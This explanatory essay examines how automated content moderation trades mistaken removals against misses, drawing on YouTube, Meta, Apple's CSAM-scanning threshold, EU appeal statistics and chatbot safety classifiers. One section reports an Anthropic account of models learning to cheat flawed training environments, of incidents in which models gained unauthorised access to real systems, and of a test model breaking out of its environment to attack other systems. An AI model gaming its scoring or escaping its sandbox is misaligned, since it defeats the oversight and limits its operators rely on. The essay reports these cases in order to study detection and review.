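The doubling of the reinstatement rate suggests that YouTube's removals became less accurate, but it doesn't show by how much. YouTube removed 5.3 million more videos than in the previous quarter and reinstated about 120,000 more. If YouTube reinstated every video it had wrongly removed, about 2% of the extra removals were mistakes. If the appealed videos were typical of all removed videos, wrongful removals rose from about 1.5 million to 5.7 million, and almost four-fifths of the extra removals were mistakes. The true share is probably between these two estimates, because people are more likely to appeal when they have a good case, but many with a good case never do.

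YouTube also reduced the harm from each mistaken removal. It stopped issuing strikes, which are penalties against a channel, for videos it removed without human review, unless it was very confident that they broke the rules. It also assigned more staff to appeals. But some creators may not have appealed because they had no strike to remove, so the second quarter's reinstatements may reflect a smaller share of YouTube's mistakes.

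The benefit is harder to measure. Taiwan FactCheck Center's *AI執法過當 YouTube擬重增人工審查比重* (2020) reports that 44% of the removed videos had no views and more than 70% had fewer than ten. YouTube therefore caught many videos early, but these figures don't measure how many harmful ones it missed. Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020) reports that software had found 95% of the removed videos. That figure counts every removed video that software found, whether or not software also made the decision to remove it.

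International Business Times' *YouTube Escalates Automated Content Moderation, Bans Thousands Of Innocent Videos* reports that YouTube attributed part of the increase to people making videos at home during the pandemic, but would not disclose how many more they had uploaded. Facebook had also sent many moderators home, and its enforcement fell. By September 2020, YouTube was planning to return more of the work to human moderators.

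### Meta raises its thresholds

In January 2025, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, set out to reduce mistaken removals. It had been removing millions of posts a day and estimated that one or two of every ten removals were mistakes. It turned off some inaccurate detectors, raised the thresholds of others and sometimes required several layers of review. For less serious violations, it began to rely more on users to report posts.

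By the end of March, Meta had halved its mistakes in the United States. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) put the reduction at more than 75%. Meta tracks the rule-breaking posts it misses by prevalence, the estimated share of views that go to such posts. Prevalence changed little at first in most categories, although bullying and harassment on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%. Violent and graphic content on Facebook changed the most.

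| Period | Prevalence of violent content on Facebook | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| January to March 2025 | about 0.09% | More sharing, and efforts to reduce mistakes |
| April to June 2025 | rose | Changes made to reduce mistakes |
| July to September 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely new training and procedures for reviewers |
| October to December 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to automatic detection |
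| April to June 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Events in the real world |

The first half of 2025 provides the best evidence of a trade-off, because Meta attributed part of the rise to its efforts to reduce mistakes. Later figures are not comparable, because Meta estimates prevalence from samples that reviewers label, and its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) says that new training changed how the reviewers label them. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) gives the same explanation for an apparent rise in nudity on Instagram, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. A change in labelling can therefore shift measured prevalence about as much as the initial change in thresholds did. Meta has since begun using AI to measure prevalence too.

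The fall in mistakes also doesn't by itself show that Meta's moderation became more accurate, because a platform that removes half as many posts with the same precision makes half as many mistakes. Social Media Today objects that Meta is presenting a decision to let more harmful content through as an improvement. Meta's first worldwide precision figures, for July to September 2025, were just over 90% for Facebook and 87% for Instagram. If the wrongful share of removals in the United States fell from 15% to 10%, total removals would have to fall by more than 60% for mistakes to fall by 75%, so most of the improvement would come from removing less. A report from the Danish Ministry of Higher Education and Science cites an analysis that found a 74% cut in moderation on Instagram in the EU during 2025.

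At the same time, Meta also ended its fact-checking programme and relaxed some of its rules on hateful content. Once a rule is gone, posts that would have broken it no longer count towards prevalence, even though users still see them. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta’s lax community standards have led to increased harassment*, reports that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found four times as many hateful comments on Facebook as in 2025. That result could be consistent with Meta's stable figures if the group counted comments that Meta now permits.

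The most recent precision figures, from Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), are higher, at about 91% for Facebook and 92% for Instagram at the end of June 2026. Nudity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08% of views after Meta deployed language models to find posts that its older systems had missed. This result is consistent with the trade-off because the detector itself improved.

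### Apple's threshold of 30 matches

Apple's 2021 plan to find known images of child sexual abuse in iCloud Photos used a different kind of threshold, one based on the number of flags against an account. It had four steps:

1. The phone calculates a hash of each photo, a short code designed to stay the same after resizing or cropping, and compares it with the hashes of known abuse images. Neither the phone nor Apple learns the result at this stage.
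2. Once an account has about 30 matches, Apple's servers can decrypt low-resolution copies of the matching photos.
3. A second, independent hash checks those copies.
4. A person looks at them and, if they show abuse, disables the account and reports it.

Apple (2021) compared 100 million harmless photographs with the database and found three false matches. For its calculations, it assumed a much higher rate of one in a million. At that rate, a library of 100,000 photos has 0.1 expected false matches. If matches occur independently, the chance of exactly k of them is approximately

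e^(−0.1) × 0.1ᵏ / k!

The table adds up these chances to show how many innocent users would reach each threshold if a billion people had libraries of this size.

| Matches required | Chance for one account | Innocent accounts flagged per billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5% | 95 million |
| 2 | 0.47% | 4.7 million |
| 3 | 0.015% | 155,000 |
| 5 | 0.000008% | 77 |
| 8 | less than 1 in a trillion | almost none |

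Apple wanted the chance of wrongly flagging any given account to be less than one in a trillion. Requiring eight matches would have met that target, but Apple required 30 because it assumed that every photo library was larger than the largest real one. At that threshold, even a library of 5 million photos would meet the target.

The calculation fails if false matches cluster. Suppose the 100,000 photos consist of bursts of 30 nearly identical shots, and either all the photos in a burst match or none do. The expected number of false matches is still 0.1, but the chance of reaching 30 false matches is about 1 in 300. Real bursts would probably not match so uniformly, but Open Privacy points out that Apple's matching algorithm might not treat all kinds of images alike. Chatbot flags have the same problem when a virologist asks many questions about one subject.

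An error in the assumed rate matters much less. Apple also tested about 500,000 pornographic images and found no false matches. By the rule of three, the true rate for such images could be as high as 6 in a million, six times Apple's assumption. At that rate, a library of 100,000 such images would produce 0.6 false matches on average, so reaching 30 by independent chance would remain practically impossible.

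Educated Guesswork explains that an attacker who had worked out how the algorithm operates could also make harmless images whose hashes match those in the database. The second hash and the human reviewer protect against this because they use different information. The design does not address misses below the threshold, so a person with 20 known abuse images would never be flagged for review. ITPro's *Apple shifts stance on CSAM scanning following widespread criticism* describes objections from customers, privacy advocates and Apple employees. Apple eventually abandoned the plan.

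### Error rates and appeals in Europe

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation, according to the European Commission. The first reports in a common format cover the second half of 2025.

TikTok (2025) reports 99.2% accuracy for the first half of 2025, when it removed 27.8 million items in the EU. For the second half, Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million* reports 112 million removals, 93.8% of them automated, and that TikTok later confirmed 97.6% of the automated decisions. The remaining 2.4% would be about 2.5 million mistakes. The error rate appears to have tripled, but the second report includes comments for the first time, so the two rates may describe different kinds of content.

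TikTok removed 175.3 million videos worldwide in the last quarter of 2025 and reinstated 8.36 million of them, or 4.8% (Business Cafe, *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*). That is twice the error rate for automated decisions in the EU, even though reinstatements leave out mistakes that nobody noticed. Differences in region and content may explain the gap. Either way, it is unsafe to compare platforms on their published accuracy without knowing how each one checks its decisions.

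The European Commission reports that users have appealed against 165 million moderation decisions under the Act and that platforms reversed 30% of them. This percentage covers only appealed decisions, so it is not an error rate for all decisions. Suppose a platform removes 1,000,000 posts, 100,000 of them wrongly. If 5% of the users whose posts were wrongly removed appeal, along with 1% of the others, the platform receives 14,000 appeals. If it accepts 80% of the justified appeals and rejects all the rest, it reinstates 4,000 posts, which is about 29% of those appealed, although only 10% of the removals were wrong.

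| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Removals that were wrong | 10% |
| Appeals that succeeded | 29% |
| Removals that the platform reversed | 0.4% |

The success rate of appeals is higher than the error rate for all removals because people with good cases are more likely to appeal. Counting reinstatements gives too low a figure for mistakes, since most people don't appeal. At YouTube, appeals amounted to less than 3% of removals in the second quarter of 2020.

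An appeal can also repeat the original mistake. Constantin (2026), in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, reports that AI often reviews users' appeals against wrongful bans. But Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), published four months earlier, says that people make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts. Even an outside body receives an unusual selection of cases. TechBuzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe's First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes* says that the centre overturned more than three-quarters of the decisions it ruled on, but that some were overturned by default because the platform had not supplied the content.

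A random sample of removals avoids these selection effects. Meta's *Precision* (2025) describes how staff relabel such samples, sometimes with two people per item and a third to settle disagreements. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) adds that the company estimates mistakes separately for each type of violation, because a single average can hide a problem. Suppose a platform removes 300 million spam posts with 95% precision and 5 million violent posts with 70% precision. Overall precision is almost 95%, and applying that figure to the violent posts would give about 270,000 wrongful removals instead of the true 1.5 million.

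Percentages can also make mistakes seem rarer than they feel to users. For the third quarter of 2025, Meta emphasised that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content. Nightingale gives the counts as 36.5 million items on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram, together more than half a million a day.

### When reviewers dismiss correct flags

Human review can reduce false positives only if reviewers judge the flags carefully. Axelsson feared that security officers would stop being careful after many false alarms, but had no direct evidence of this. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a similar failure at an AI company.

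Anthropic trains its models partly on practice tasks with automatic scoring, called environments. Some have flaws that let a model earn a high score by cheating. Automated monitors flag suspicious environments, and a person decides what to do with each. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could vet them, and flawed ones were accumulating faster than staff could filter or fix them. In some cases, reviewers dismissed correct flags as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

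In April, Anthropic stopped changing its training environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of those in use and reinstated them only after repairs. It is also tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag and expects to make its monitors more precise.

Anthropic's case is direct evidence that human reviewers can discard a detector's correct flags, but weaker evidence of alert fatigue, because Anthropic does not say how many correct flags its reviewers dismissed or why. More than a tenth of the environments needed repairs, so real problems were not rare, and overwork or unclear criteria may explain the dismissals better than a long run of false alarms. Even occasional dismissals reduce the share of problems caught. If a detector catches 95% of the flawed environments and reviewers dismiss a fifth of those flags, the system catches only 76%. A company can measure the reviewers'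 share of the misses by adding cases it already knows are flawed to the review queue.

Anthropic suspects that flaws in its training environments contributed to incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. To test the effect of such flaws, it trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating. In cybersecurity simulations, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. Anthropic's production models behaved less badly in the same simulations. Dismissing a flag can therefore cause harm long after the review, because the model may apply what it learned to other tasks.

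Meta is replacing much of its human review with language models. Wallace (2026), in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings*, reports that the models had taken over about half of Meta's review requests by June 2026, and that Meta aimed for at least 90% for some violations by the end of the year. Meta says the models make 13% fewer errors than human reviewers and find 10% more violations. If so, a human reviewer's decision is not a reliable standard for judging a detector.

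An average error rate doesn't show how serious the errors are. On October 17, Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, a US protest movement, for about 90 minutes at the height of a day of action. The same mistake on a quiet day would have harmed the organisers much less. During Brazil's presidential election, Meta told a court that a person would review any automatic restriction on the campaigns' advertising accounts within two hours. That reserves scarce reviewers for the accounts where a false positive does the most damage.

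*Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes interviews in which Meta employees said that some teams had lost a third to half of their staff, that the AI struggled with nuance, especially outside English, and that users found mistakes harder to fix. Meta denies enforcing its rules based on political affiliation and cites its lower average error rate. Both accounts could be accurate if the models are better on common cases and worse on unusual ones.

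### How far the comparison with chatbots goes

Meta wrongly removes less than 0.1% of content, which is similar to the refusal rate that Anthropic used to tune its Constitutional Classifiers. But about nine in ten of Meta's removals are correct, compared with about one in eleven flags in the opening chatbot example. This is because Meta removes up to 1% of everything people post, while the example assumes that only 1 in 10,000 exchanges is harmful. Reviewers of chatbot flags for rare harms would therefore spend far more of their time on false alarms than Meta's reviewers do.

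A platform can also remove a post after publication, which still prevents most of the harm if few people have seen it. A chatbot's answer, however, reaches the one person who wanted it as soon as the model writes it. Reviewing the answer later can lead to a ban or help improve the detector, but it can't take the answer back. Chatbot safeguards for serious harms therefore have to act before or during the answer, when there is rarely time for a person to decide.

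Misses are easier to find on a platform because other users see harmful posts and can report them. Meta could therefore search less actively for minor violations, and an outside group could count hateful comments itself. In a private conversation with a chatbot, the attacker may be the only witness to a miss, so a company that raises its detection threshold can't expect user reports to catch what the detector no longer flags.
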